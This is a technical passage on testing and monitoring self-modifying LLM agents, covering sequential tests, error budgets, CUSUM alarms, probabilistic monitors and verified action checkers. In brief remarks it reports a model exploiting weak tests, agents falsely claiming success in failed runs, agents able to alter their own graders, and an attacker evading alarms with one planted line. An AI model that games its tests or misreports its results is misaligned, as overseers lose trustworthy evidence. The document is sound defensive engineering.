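Bhardwaj proposes a rule with these three verdicts. The new version fails if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least δ. It passes if the fall isn't significant and the test was large enough to detect one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The second condition for failing is meant to stop developers from blocking a release over a trivial difference. But when the true fall is exactly δ, it also prevents a "fail" verdict about half the time, however many runs the tester does, because the observed fall is smaller than δ. With 340 runs per version and a true fall from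 95% to 90%, the rule gives "fail" about 50% of the time, "inconclusive" 30% and "pass" 20%. According to Bhardwaj's theorem, the rule should detect this fall at least 80% of the time, but the proof leaves out the second condition.

A rule based on a confidence interval for the fall avoids this problem. The new version fails if the whole interval lies above zero, and passes if the whole interval lies below δ. If the interval lies between zero and δ, both conditions are met. The agent has then got slightly worse, and the shop should decide in advance whether it accepts that. If neither condition is met, the result is inconclusive. With a 90% interval and δ at 5 points, an agent whose success rate is still 95% has about an 80% chance of passing after 235 runs per version.

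Even a sound test lets small losses through, and they can add up. If each of ten updates lowers the agent's score by one point and the shop compares each version only with the one before it, every update could pass while the agent gets ten points worse. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites work on medical prediction software in which Feng, Emerson and Simon call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The shop can guard against it by also comparing each new version with one fixed early version.

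### Making each run count

Running both versions on the same tickets usually gives a more sensitive test, because both then face the same hard tickets. Suppose both versions handle the same 400 tickets. Both are right on 355 and both are wrong on 15, while only the old version is right on 22 and only the new version is right on 8. Only the 30 tickets on which they differ help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this badly on those 30 tickets about 0.8% of the time. Comparing overall accuracy, 94.25% for the old version and 90.75% for the new, without using the fact that the tickets were the same gives weaker evidence, with a probability of about 3%.

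The shop can also save money by keeping the old version's results and running only the new one. But if the model provider has changed something in the meantime, the effects of that change will look like effects of the shop's edit. Rerunning part of the old version's test on the same day as the new one helps to separate the two. If the old version has also got worse, the edit is probably not the whole cause of the new version's decline.

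A shop that tests 50 kinds of ticket separately at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms from each harmless release. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next smallest with 5%/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit.

None of this shows whether the test tickets cover enough of what the agent does. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for this, and that practitioners rely on judgments specific to each project. Bhardwaj borrows a partial answer from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once or twice. If the test runs followed d different sequences of actions, of which f_1 appeared once and f_2 twice, the estimated total is

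d + f_1² / (2 · f_2)

If a test finds 40 different sequences, 20 of them seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimated total is 80, so the test has probably missed at least half. A new version may follow different sequences from the old one, so the estimate is worth repeating after every change.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Finishing all 340 runs wastes money if the answer is obvious after 50. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the results after every run and stop early. It works best when the old success rate is known. Suppose this rate is 95%, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 90% with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall.

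The tester keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each run, the tester adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 90% than at 95%:

- a failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69
- a success adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054

The test stops with the verdict "fail" if the total rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and with "pass" if it falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The tester continues while the total is between these limits.

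An agent passes after 42 runs if all of them succeed. If an agent fails two of its first 40 runs, the total is −0.67, and it passes after 30 more successes in a row. If it fails seven of its first 40 runs, the total is 3.07, and it fails the test by run 40 at the latest.

The test takes about 120 runs on average if the success rate is still 95% and about 115 if it has fallen to 90%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 220. The sequential test takes longest when the true success rate is about 93%, averaging about 175 runs. The shop should set a maximum number of runs in advance and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

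The tickets must come in random order, because a batch of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon. The test is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the 95% figure came from 300 old runs, the true rate could easily be 93%. An agent still at 93% would then fail the test nearly four times in ten, even though it hasn't changed.

### What AgentAssay measured

AgentAssay is an open-source program that combines these tests with several ways to cut their cost. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher and the report's only author, reports 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of 227 dollars. The main reported results are that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%, that a method called behavioural fingerprinting had 86% power to detect changes, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests, and that the complete system reduced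 costs by 100%.

A fingerprint here is a list of 14 numbers summarising a trajectory, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it encountered errors and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the old and new runs. This can reveal changes that don't affect the result. If the refund agent starts searching the policy twice before each decision, its fingerprint changes even if every refund is still correct.

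The comparison with pass/fail tests is misleading, though. The success rate stayed at 100% for every model and task in this experiment, so the pass/fail tests were right to raise no alarm, but the report counts this as 0% power. The 86% is the rate at which the fingerprint test found a difference in behaviour. It doesn't show whether the test would catch a harmful change, or how many of its alarms would be about harmless ones. To interpret the figure, a reader would also need to know how often the test raises an alarm when a version is compared with itself. The report gives inconsistent figures for fingerprinting, 86% in one place and 79% in another. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately damaged agents are still in preparation.

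The 78% saving comes from an easy case in which no run failed, so every sequential test stopped as early as it could, after about 22 runs instead of 100. For the shop's agent, which fails on 5% of tickets, the saving was closer to half. The tasks in the easy case were also tiny, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, and cost a fraction of a cent each. The report's argument for cheaper testing is about complex runs that cost $5 to $15.

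The 100% saving comes from analysing stored trajectories without running the agent. This is a good way to check old runs against a new rule, such as a limit on refunds. It can't show whether a new version has got worse, because a new version has no stored trajectories. Bhardwaj says so in the report, which makes the headline claim hard to defend.

A changed fingerprint is easy to detect, and the shop can still use it to choose which tickets to inspect first. A person can then decide whether the new behaviour is better, worse or just different.

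### When the agent chooses its own changes

A self-modifying agent may propose hundreds of edits to its prompts, notes or tools and keep those that raise its test score. If it tests 100 useless edits, each at the 5% significance level, about five will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

Choosing the version with the highest score makes this worse. If 100 versions each have a true success rate of 95% and each is tested on 300 runs, the highest score will typically be about 98%. An owner who relies on that score will believe the chosen version fails only 2% of the time, when its true failure rate is still 5%.

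Retesting an edit only on the tickets that prompted it is misleading too. If the agent gets each of 30 failed tickets right half the time, it will solve about 15 of them on a second attempt even without the edit. The edit may also have broken tickets the agent used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem in systems that generate edits from failures.

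They split the effect of an edit into gains on failures and changes on tasks that used to succeed. If Z is the current failure rate and d is the largest average change that the shop allows on the successes, an edit is certain to help overall when its contribution from fixing failures is greater than

(1 − Z) · d

If an agent fails 5% of the time and the allowance is 2 percentage points, this comes to 1.9 points, so the edit would have to fix more than 38% of the failures, even before accounting for measurement error.

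This rule treats every permitted change as a possible loss, so it stops working for very good agents. With an allowance of 2 points and a total measurement error of 2 points, it can't approve further improvements once the agent's success rate reaches about 96%. Cai and colleagues also offer a rule that measures each edit's actual losses, which can approve improvements above that rate. But only small gains are left near 100%, and they still take many runs to confirm.

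### Fresh tasks and an error budget

Wu and colleagues propose a fuller procedure for accepting edits, a statistical version of the Gödel machine. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn, so the statistical version requires test evidence instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) also replaces proof with testing, and uses the results to guide its search for better versions of its own code.

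In the statistical version, the agent can use practice tasks as much as it likes to find a promising edit. The tester then freezes the old and new versions and compares them on newly drawn tasks. The practice scores play no part in the decision. To control luck over a long series of edits, the tester also divides a total error budget among them. If the budget is 5%, the k-th edit to reach the final test can have the error rate

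α_k = 5% / [k(k + 1)]

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of accepting an edit that doesn't improve the agent, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many edits follow, so the chance of ever accepting such an edit is at most 5%. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share, and restarting the software must not reset the count.

The shop can divide the budget in other ways. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions halving the rate with each edit, which also keeps the total within the budget but eventually requires a very large number of runs. The table shows how many runs each edit needs compared with an ordinary test at the 5% level, for the same improvement and 80% power.

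| Edit | Runs needed with 5%/[k(k + 1)] | Runs needed with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10th | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 100th | 4.5 times | about 25 times |

New tickets with checked answers are expensive, so the tester may want to draw from the same pool again. Wu and colleagues show that this is valid if the tester freezes each edit before making a new random draw, but the result applies only to that pool. An agent that has saved the answers to the shop's 5,000 test tickets will pass because it has improved on those tickets, even if it does no better on new ones.

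A method called the reusable holdout limits this kind of leak. The agent scores each edit on practice tickets, and software outside its control compares that score with the score on a hidden set. If the two are close, the agent learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it receives the hidden score with random noise added. Each reply reveals very little about any single hidden ticket, so the agent can't easily tune itself to the set. After a certain number of large differences, the shop has to replace the hidden tickets.

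All of these methods fail if the agent can alter the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the grader, the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no edit can change. Models do exploit weak tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. A shop whose agent can write to any file on a server should keep its test tickets on a different server.

### Evidence that allows constant checking

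The error budget relies on each test keeping to its stated error rate. An ordinary test does so only if the tester sets the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every few runs and stops as soon as the result is significant has many chances to get a significant result by luck. An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the tester checks the results.

An e-value works like a bet. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the edit is an improvement. Each new ticket goes to both versions. If only the new version succeeds, the stake is multiplied by 1.25, and if only the old one succeeds, by 0.75. If they do equally well, the stake stays the same. In general, with X as the new score minus the old and λ as the fraction at risk, each ticket multiplies the stake by

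1 + λX

If the edit is useless, this is a fair bet at best, so the stake isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α times its starting amount is then at most α. The first edit is tested at an error rate of 2.5%, so the stake must grow from one dollar to 40 before the tester can accept the edit. After 26 tickets on which only the new version succeeded and 7 on which only the old one did, the stake is about 44 dollars, which is enough. The guarantee holds no matter when the tester stops.

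Wald's sequential test uses the same idea. Its total is the logarithm of a stake bet on a fall in the success rate, and its upper limit of 2.89 corresponds to a stake of 18 dollars. Unlike Wald's test, the e-value bet doesn't require a known baseline. Risking a small fraction of the stake makes it grow slowly, but risking a large fraction can lose money even on a real improvement if the improvement is small.

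### How well the procedures work

Wu and colleagues tested their procedure on a numerical problem small enough that the true effect of every edit was known. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. A system that accepted edits after a quick check on eight tasks adopted at least one useless or harmful edit in 76.5% of the series. With the full procedure, this never happened, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% versus 75.8%), but testing took almost nine times as many comparisons. Giving each edit its own careful test at the 5% level, with no shared budget, also let through no useless or harmful edits and needed fewer comparisons than the full procedure. On a stricter version of the problem, even the system using the quick check adopted no such edits.

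In further simulations, the shared budget cut the proportion of series with any mistaken edit from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but it also rejected more useful edits, and the systems ended up performing worse. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were edits with no effect. In one setting, the chance of detecting a small improvement was 29% at the 5% significance level and 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth edit.

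A shop should therefore ask how much harm a mistaken edit could do. If a useless edit only makes a prompt longer, separate tests at the 5% level may be good enough. A strict error budget makes more sense for edits to the rules on who receives money. Neither approach protects against harms that the score leaves out, and learning can make an agent better at its tasks but also more dangerous. Every edit therefore also needs to pass a separate test for forbidden actions.

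The only test on a real learning system used an image classifier. The first edit, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 new draws, and the procedure accepted it. The second seemed to add 0.43 points on the practice images but lowered accuracy by 0.02 points in the final test, so the procedure rejected it. This shows the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions about a classifier are little evidence of how it would work for a language agent.

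*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds the procedure into a coding agent. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta notes that each result comes from a single run. If the agent varies as much as those that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, two runs of an unchanged system would often differ by three or four tasks. Sengupta also left out the e-value test for changes to the harness because it took too long, so the step that matters most here remains untried on a working agent.

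Sengupta points out that the theoretical guarantees behind many learning methods assume that tasks and graders come from outside the agent, while a self-modifying agent influences both. For instance, if the refund agent becomes more generous, customers may start sending more doubtful claims. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees still hold in such cases.

### Allowing only changes that a tester can check

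The shop can make testing much easier by limiting what the agent may change. In Sengupta's system, the language model stays frozen, and one part of the system learns only how often to use each short instruction on a fixed list. A tester can examine every instruction on such a list in advance, although the agent still behaves randomly under each one.

Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, describes an agent that makes decisions using a finite list of explicit rules. Defined checks look for particular kinds of failure, and each kind leads to one of three permitted edits: adding a rule, deleting a rule or changing which rule takes priority. The revised list must then pass a test on simulations that were not used in the repair.

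Garrone tried this in a simplified simulation of a business that manages its stock with limited money, and reports three outcomes. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could repair them. Some edits helped a little but broke another limit, so the procedure rejected them. In the third case, removing a smoothing rule had made orders erratic, and one edit fixed the problem. This last result is encouraging, but a method that changes one rule at a time is ideally suited to a failure caused by deleting one rule.

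For the refund agent, the rules might be "refund damaged goods reported within 30 days" and "send disputed cases to a person". With 20 rules, there are 20 possible deletions and 190 ways to swap the priority of two rules. If the agent can also add any of 40 rules that the shop has written in advance, it has 250 possible edits. The shop can divide its error budget among them from the start. Better still, if the rules are ordinary code, the shop can replay 10,000 old tickets and list every decision that an edit would change. It then doesn't need to estimate the difference from a random sample, and a person can read the list before approving the edit.

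This only works for the part of the agent that follows the rules. A language model still has to decide whether the customer's message describes damaged goods, and its decision can vary from run to run or change with a model update. The shop therefore has to test repeatedly how the model reads messages, though the answer to a question like "does this customer report damage?" is much easier to grade than a whole conversation.

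Limiting an agent to these edits makes it less flexible. It can't write a new tool or work out a policy for a kind of complaint that no rule mentions. It also can't make a repair that needs two edits at once if each edit makes things worse on its own. A general research or coding agent would lose most of its value, but a refund agent would lose much less, since the shop already has a written policy and can send any ticket that no rule covers to its staff.

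## Checking an agent while it is in use

Regression tests only work on versions that last long enough to test. If the refund agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and saves a note after one in twenty, it goes through 50 versions a day. Testing each one on 340 tickets would take 17,000 runs a day. The shop therefore also needs checks that run while the agent works, and these differ in what they can guarantee.

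| Check | What it looks at | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on the failure rate | Graded results of finished runs | A limit on false alarms, and an average delay in noticing a rise of a given size |
| Learned probability model | The steps of recent runs | An estimate of where the current run is heading, if the agent still behaves as it did in those runs |
| Small verified checker | The action the agent is about to take | That no action breaking a written rule goes through |

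### An alarm on the failure rate

Factories have long used a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to notice when a process gets worse. Suppose the refund agent normally fails 1% of the time and the shop wants to know quickly if this rises to 3%. After each graded ticket, software adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 3% than at 1%:

- a failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10
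- a success adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020

Wald's pre-release test uses the same kind of score, but here the total never goes below zero. Otherwise, after six good months, it could take thousands of failures to bring the total back up. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h.

If the failure rate stays at 1%, the average number of tickets between false alarms is at least e^h, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). A threshold of 9.2 therefore guarantees about 10,000 tickets. Once the rate has risen to 3%, the total grows on average by

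0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

per ticket, so it takes about 9.2/0.0132, or 700 tickets, to reach the threshold. About 21 of those tickets will be failures. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain that no method with the same limit on false alarms can do much better when that limit is strict, provided both failure rates are known.

The guarantee of 10,000 tickets between false alarms is very cautious, though. A closer calculation for these two rates gives an average of about 1.6 million. A shop that accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tickets can use a threshold of about 4.2 and detect the rise much sooner. The last two columns show the results if the shop grades only a random tenth of its tickets.

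| Threshold | Graded tickets between false alarms | Graded tickets before detection | All tickets before detection, one in ten graded | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | about 1.6 million | about 700 | about 7,000 | about 210 |
| 4.2 | about 10,000 | about 280 | about 2,800 | about 84 |

The alarm needs the same number of graded tickets whether every ticket is graded or only a tenth, so grading a tenth makes detection ten times slower. At 1,000 tickets a day and the higher threshold, the agent would make wrong decisions for a week before the alarm went off.

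The alarm can also take a very long time to detect a rise smaller than the one the shop chose. With these scores, the total tends to grow only when the failure rate is above about 1.8%. If the rate rises to 1.5%, the alarm with a threshold of 9.2 takes about 18,000 graded tickets on average to go off. Choosing scores for a rise to 1.5% would cut this to roughly 8,400. The shop should choose scores for the smallest rise it cares about and accept that small rises take a long time to detect.

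Grading mistakes can also cause false alarms. The grader described earlier, which fails 2% of good runs and misses 10% of bad ones, would report a failure rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. An alarm expecting 1% would therefore sound after about 800 tickets even if nothing had changed. To avoid this, the shop can set the scores using the rates the grader would report, 2.9% and 4.6%. With a threshold of 9.2, detection then takes about 2,000 graded tickets instead of 700.

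Relying on the agent's own reports would be worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that state when they have finished a task. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, these agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. If the refund agent behaved similarly, a failure rate of 3% would look like 0.7%, and the alarm probably wouldn't go off. Language models used as graders also often missed these failures, because they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. It's safer to grade refunds by checking the order database.

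### Harder tickets and outdated notes

An agent can fail more often in January just because more customers dispute their refunds. Surgeons have a similar problem when they monitor complications, because some patients are sicker than others. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) tracked 45 surgeons in Lyon and adjusted each operation's score for the patient's predicted risk. They used simulation to set thresholds for detecting when the rate of serious complications had doubled.

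The shop can do the same with its tickets. If p is the expected failure rate for this kind of ticket and the shop wants to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, the scores are

- for a failure, ln[2 / (1 + p)]
- for a success, −ln(1 + p)

With an expected failure rate of 2% for plain tickets and 20% for disputed ones, a failure adds 0.67 on a plain ticket and 0.51 on a disputed one. A success subtracts 0.02 on a plain ticket and 0.18 on a disputed one. An increase in disputes alone no longer pushes the total up, but customers still receive more wrong decisions, so the shop should keep an unadjusted alarm as well. If only the unadjusted alarm sounds, harder tickets are the more likely cause.

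A similar alarm can help a self-modifying agent decide which of its notes to trust. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that many memory systems effectively let one success cancel one failure. This works badly when a note is only partly outdated. Suppose a note used to lead to wrong answers 5% of the time and now does so 25% of the time. Successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the note's score usually keeps rising. In this case, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. In tests on five language models answering questions about changing facts, simple counters produced 7.0 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as the paper's method when neither received information about the changes.

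The agent also needs enough graded uses of a new note before relying on it. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives about 21 graded uses to distinguish a note that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of trusting the worse one. If the shop grades a tenth of tickets, collecting 21 grades takes about 210 uses. If the facts behind the note change after every 100 uses on average, the agent can safely rely on the note only about an eighth of the time.

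A failure-rate alarm can't prevent the failures it counts, and it doesn't identify their cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may be in the customers' requests, the model, the search system, the tools or the rules on refusals. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead uses cumulative sums during a single run to track how unusual the agent's behaviour is. This can warn of trouble before the run ends, though unusual steps aren't always wrong.

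### A probability model learned from live behaviour

AgentGuard (2025), the system that Koohestani proposes, builds a model of the agent's steps and uses it to estimate what will happen next. It has four stages:

1. The harness logs every action and its result.
2. Software matches each logged event to one of a short list of states. A developer writes this list by hand.
3. The system counts how often each action leads from one state to another, and updates these shares as new events arrive.
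4. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of reaching a given state, such as a failed task. If the result crosses a limit, the system alerts a person or triggers an automatic response.

Suppose the refund agent's bad state is "paid without looking up the order", and its logs give these shares:

| Current state | Looks up the order | Asks a question | Pays without looking up |
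|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the message | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Has asked a question | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Let x be the probability of reaching the bad state after a question. The agent either pays at once or asks again and faces the same risk, so

x = 0.10 + 0.10x, which gives x ≈ 0.11

At the start of the run, the estimated risk is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.11, or about 1.6%. It rises to 11% as soon as the agent asks a question. The harness could then require a lookup before anything has gone wrong.

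This example uses the agent's average behaviour. AgentGuard instead uses a Markov decision process, a model that separates the agent's choice of action from the action's results. The model checker calculates the highest probability of an outcome over all the choices the agent could make. For a bad state, this gives a useful worst case. But Koohestani also uses the highest probability of success to predict whether a repair will work, which is too optimistic unless the agent always makes the best choice. A realistic forecast has to include how often the agent makes each choice.

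Koohestani demonstrated AgentGuard on RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools, using states such as "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug". The demonstration showed that AgentGuard's parts can work together, but Koohestani reports no figures on how accurate the probabilities were or how many failures AgentGuard prevented. Koohestani also notes that repeatedly rechecking the whole model could take a lot of computation for complex agents.

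*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a related system that has had more testing. Its model learns from recorded runs before it starts monitoring. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms. With household agents, telling the agent to reconsider when the risk was high cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, but the agent completed only 80.4% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found that ProbGuard was the only study in its collection to treat safety as a matter of probability.

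Both systems depend on the list of states. If the state "has read the message" covers both polite requests and attempts at fraud, the model gives them the same risk. Rare steps are another problem. If the agent has visited a state 300 times and never paid without a lookup, simple counting gives that step a probability of zero, although the true figure could be as high as 1%. ProbGuard avoids zero probabilities by adding a small amount to the count of every possible step.

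### How much history to keep

After an agent changes, its old logs no longer reflect how it behaves. Suppose an agent paid without a lookup in 1% of 10,000 runs, then saved a careless note and now does so in 6% of runs. After 1,000 more runs, a model that counts all 11,000 runs equally estimates the rate at about 1.5%, well below the current rate.

Keeping only recent runs solves this problem but makes the estimate noisier. If the rate p drifts steadily by v per run, the average over the last n runs lags behind the current rate by about vn/2, while random error is about √[p(1 − p)/n]. The combined error is smallest when

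n³ = 2p(1 − p)/v²

For a rate of 2% that rises by one percentage point every 1,000 runs, the best estimate uses about the 730 most recent runs. It will still typically be off by 0.6 percentage points. If the agent changes ten times more slowly, the best estimate uses about the 3,400 most recent runs, and the error is smaller.

The shop usually won't know in advance how fast the agent will change. If the version record shows a new model or prompt, the shop can restart the count from that moment. When small notes arrive all day, there is no clear point at which to restart. One option is to keep both a short and a long history of runs, and to investigate when their results differ. Either way, the calculated probability is only as reliable as the assumption that the agent will behave as it did in the runs used to calculate it.

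### A small checker that can be verified

The shop can also use a few lines of provably correct code to check each action before the agent takes it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* because they consider it infeasible at present to understand AI components well enough to rule out faults. They propose surrounding the AI with simpler components that catch its errors, so that the whole system can be dependable even if the AI is not. If those components also use AI, still simpler ones should guard them.

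The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, works in a similar way. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep it safe. For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a fixed program that pays nothing and sends the ticket to a person. The switch has to happen before the agent issues a refund, because the fixed program can't get the money back.

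The obvious rule is that no refund may exceed the order total. But an agent could obey this rule and still refund the full price twice. The checker should instead require

new refund + earlier refunds on the order ≤ amount the customer paid

A programmer can prove this rule in the same way as a fixed refund limit. The proof assumes that the order records are correct and that every refund goes through the payment tool. It stays valid when the agent's model, prompt or memory changes, as long as the agent can't edit or bypass the checker. The other two checks don't have this advantage.

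A check can also fail if the record changes before the agent acts. If two runs check the same order at once, both may see no earlier refunds, and both may pay. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this problem by simulating 16 kinds of operation on a real database system. When they forced a change between the check and the write, checking first and then writing led to unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same as having no check. Doing the check and the write as one step prevented all of these, but the choice of which condition to check made a large difference.

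| Condition for going ahead | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record has not changed since the agent read it | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that the rule depends on still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The third condition worked best because some changes to a record, such as a new delivery comment, don't make a refund unsafe. But it only protects against problems that the rule covers. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the written rules, all five got through. They also found that the software should keep track of which version of the record the agent read, because 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes when they relied on the version number that the model wrote down.

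### False alarms and lost tasks

Simple rules can block a lot of legitimate work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate agents. One rule required approval before any payment. The rules detected 70.1% of successful attacks but also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, where most legitimate jobs involve payments, they raised alarms in 79.2% of harmless runs.

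The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment counted as unapproved. A shop that records approvals could expect fewer false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the rules switched on, so it is unknown how many fewer tasks the agents would have completed.

More specific rules can test where information came from, such as whether the account number for a payment came from a trusted source. But an attacker could avoid 94% to 99% of the alarms in the simplest version of this check by planting one line of text. Requiring the number to come from the agent's own lookup prevented this without adding false alarms.

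*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured task success on the 50 airline tasks of a newer version of *τ-bench*. The benchmark's tools carry out any properly formatted request, even one that airline policy forbids. Adding four rules that checked each change before it was made raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

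Rules can increase success when forbidden actions are a common cause of failure, but their accuracy varied widely. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while the baggage rule was right only 2 times out of 42. Some agents also got stuck after a block. On one task, the agent kept running into the same rule and failed all five attempts. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own policies, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the rules. The drop could be due to chance, but a programming mistake in the rules did block some valid retries.

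Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks they had selected them for, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. The result for a newer model, GPT-5.2, was similar (61.2% to 71.6%), but they didn't repeat that experiment. A shop can try out its own rules by spending a few weeks logging the actions they would block, without blocking any. Staff can then check how many of those actions should have been blocked.

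### What a verified checker leaves out

A proof only shows that the checker follows its rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces wrong decisions, even if the checker applies the rule consistently. Many requirements can't be written as rules like this. Code can compare two amounts, but it can't tell from the order database whether the customer dropped the kettle, or judge whether the agent's reply was fair.

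The agent can also make a wrong decision that the rules permit. If a customer lies about a 40-dollar kettle, a full refund is wrong but doesn't exceed the price. With 1,000 tickets a day at an average of 40 dollars, an agent that approved every claim could pay out 40,000 dollars a day without breaking the rule. A second rule could require a person's approval once the day's refunds reach 2,000 dollars. This provably limits the loss from permitted mistakes, but it delays honest customers on busy days.

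Some systems write new checks as they encounter new risks. Yang and colleagues' system outperformed four other defences in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model they tried. But a proof about a checker no longer applies once the system rewrites that checker. The hard limits on payments should stay in fixed code, and the checks that the system writes should only be able to add restrictions.

### Stopping, handing over and going back

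When a check finds a problem, the shop can stop the agent, pass its work to people, or return to an earlier version. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a faulty train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. A refund agent can usually stop safely before a payment. If it stops after the payment but before recording it, someone may later pay the customer again. The payment tool should therefore finish or cancel its current step before the agent shuts down.

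People need enough time to take over. If the shop's rules raised false alarms as often as the general rules did on AgentDojo, about 290 harmless tickets a day would go to staff, who may tire and start approving them without looking. When a single payment is blocked, it can go to a person while the agent continues with other tickets. When the failure rate sets off an alarm, the shop needs a broader response, such as sending all disputed tickets to staff until it finds the cause.

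To return to an earlier version, the shop restores the model, prompts, tools and memory in its version record. This may be impossible if the model provider has withdrawn the old model. Restoring the old version also removes useful notes that the agent has saved since then, and it won't help if the agent is failing because customers' requests have become harder. The shop should retest the restored version on recent tickets, since its old failure rate came from an older mix of requests.

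Restoring the old version of the agent doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as paying refunds and sending emails. The shop can sometimes compensate for an action, for example by asking a customer to return an overpayment, but the customer may refuse. Repeating an action can also do harm. If the shop restarts unfinished tickets after the restoration, some customers may be refunded twice unless each refund has a unique number that the payment tool accepts only once.

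The agent may also have left traces outside its own memory. Suppose a bad note made it too generous, and it wrote "refund approved, customer clearly right" in hundreds of customer records. The shop deletes the note and restores the old memory. The restored agent reads those records as examples for similar cases and becomes too generous again. Files on shared drives, newly installed tools and messages to other agents can have the same effect.

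To correct a faulty version's mistakes, the shop needs a log of everything the agent changed outside its own configuration, including which version made each change. The shop can then find every refund and record that came from the faulty version. If it grades a tenth of its tickets and uses the higher alarm threshold, it will have seen only about 21 of roughly 210 wrong decisions by the time the alarm sounds. Someone must then check the ungraded tickets to find the other 189 or so.

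## Explaining what the agent did and why its behaviour changed

When an alarm goes off or a customer complains, somebody has to explain what the refund agent did. They may be asked any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What happened in this run? | The full trajectory, including every tool reply |
| How likely was that? | Repeated runs of the same version in the same situation |
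| What in the configuration made it likely? | Repeated runs with one element changed |
| Why does this version behave differently from an earlier one? | Runs of both versions and of the versions between them |

A log only shows what happened, but people often use it to explain why. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects to studies in which a person or a language model reads finished runs and labels each failure with a cause. One such study, MAST, sorted agent failures into 14 types and reported that failures to check results are also common in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

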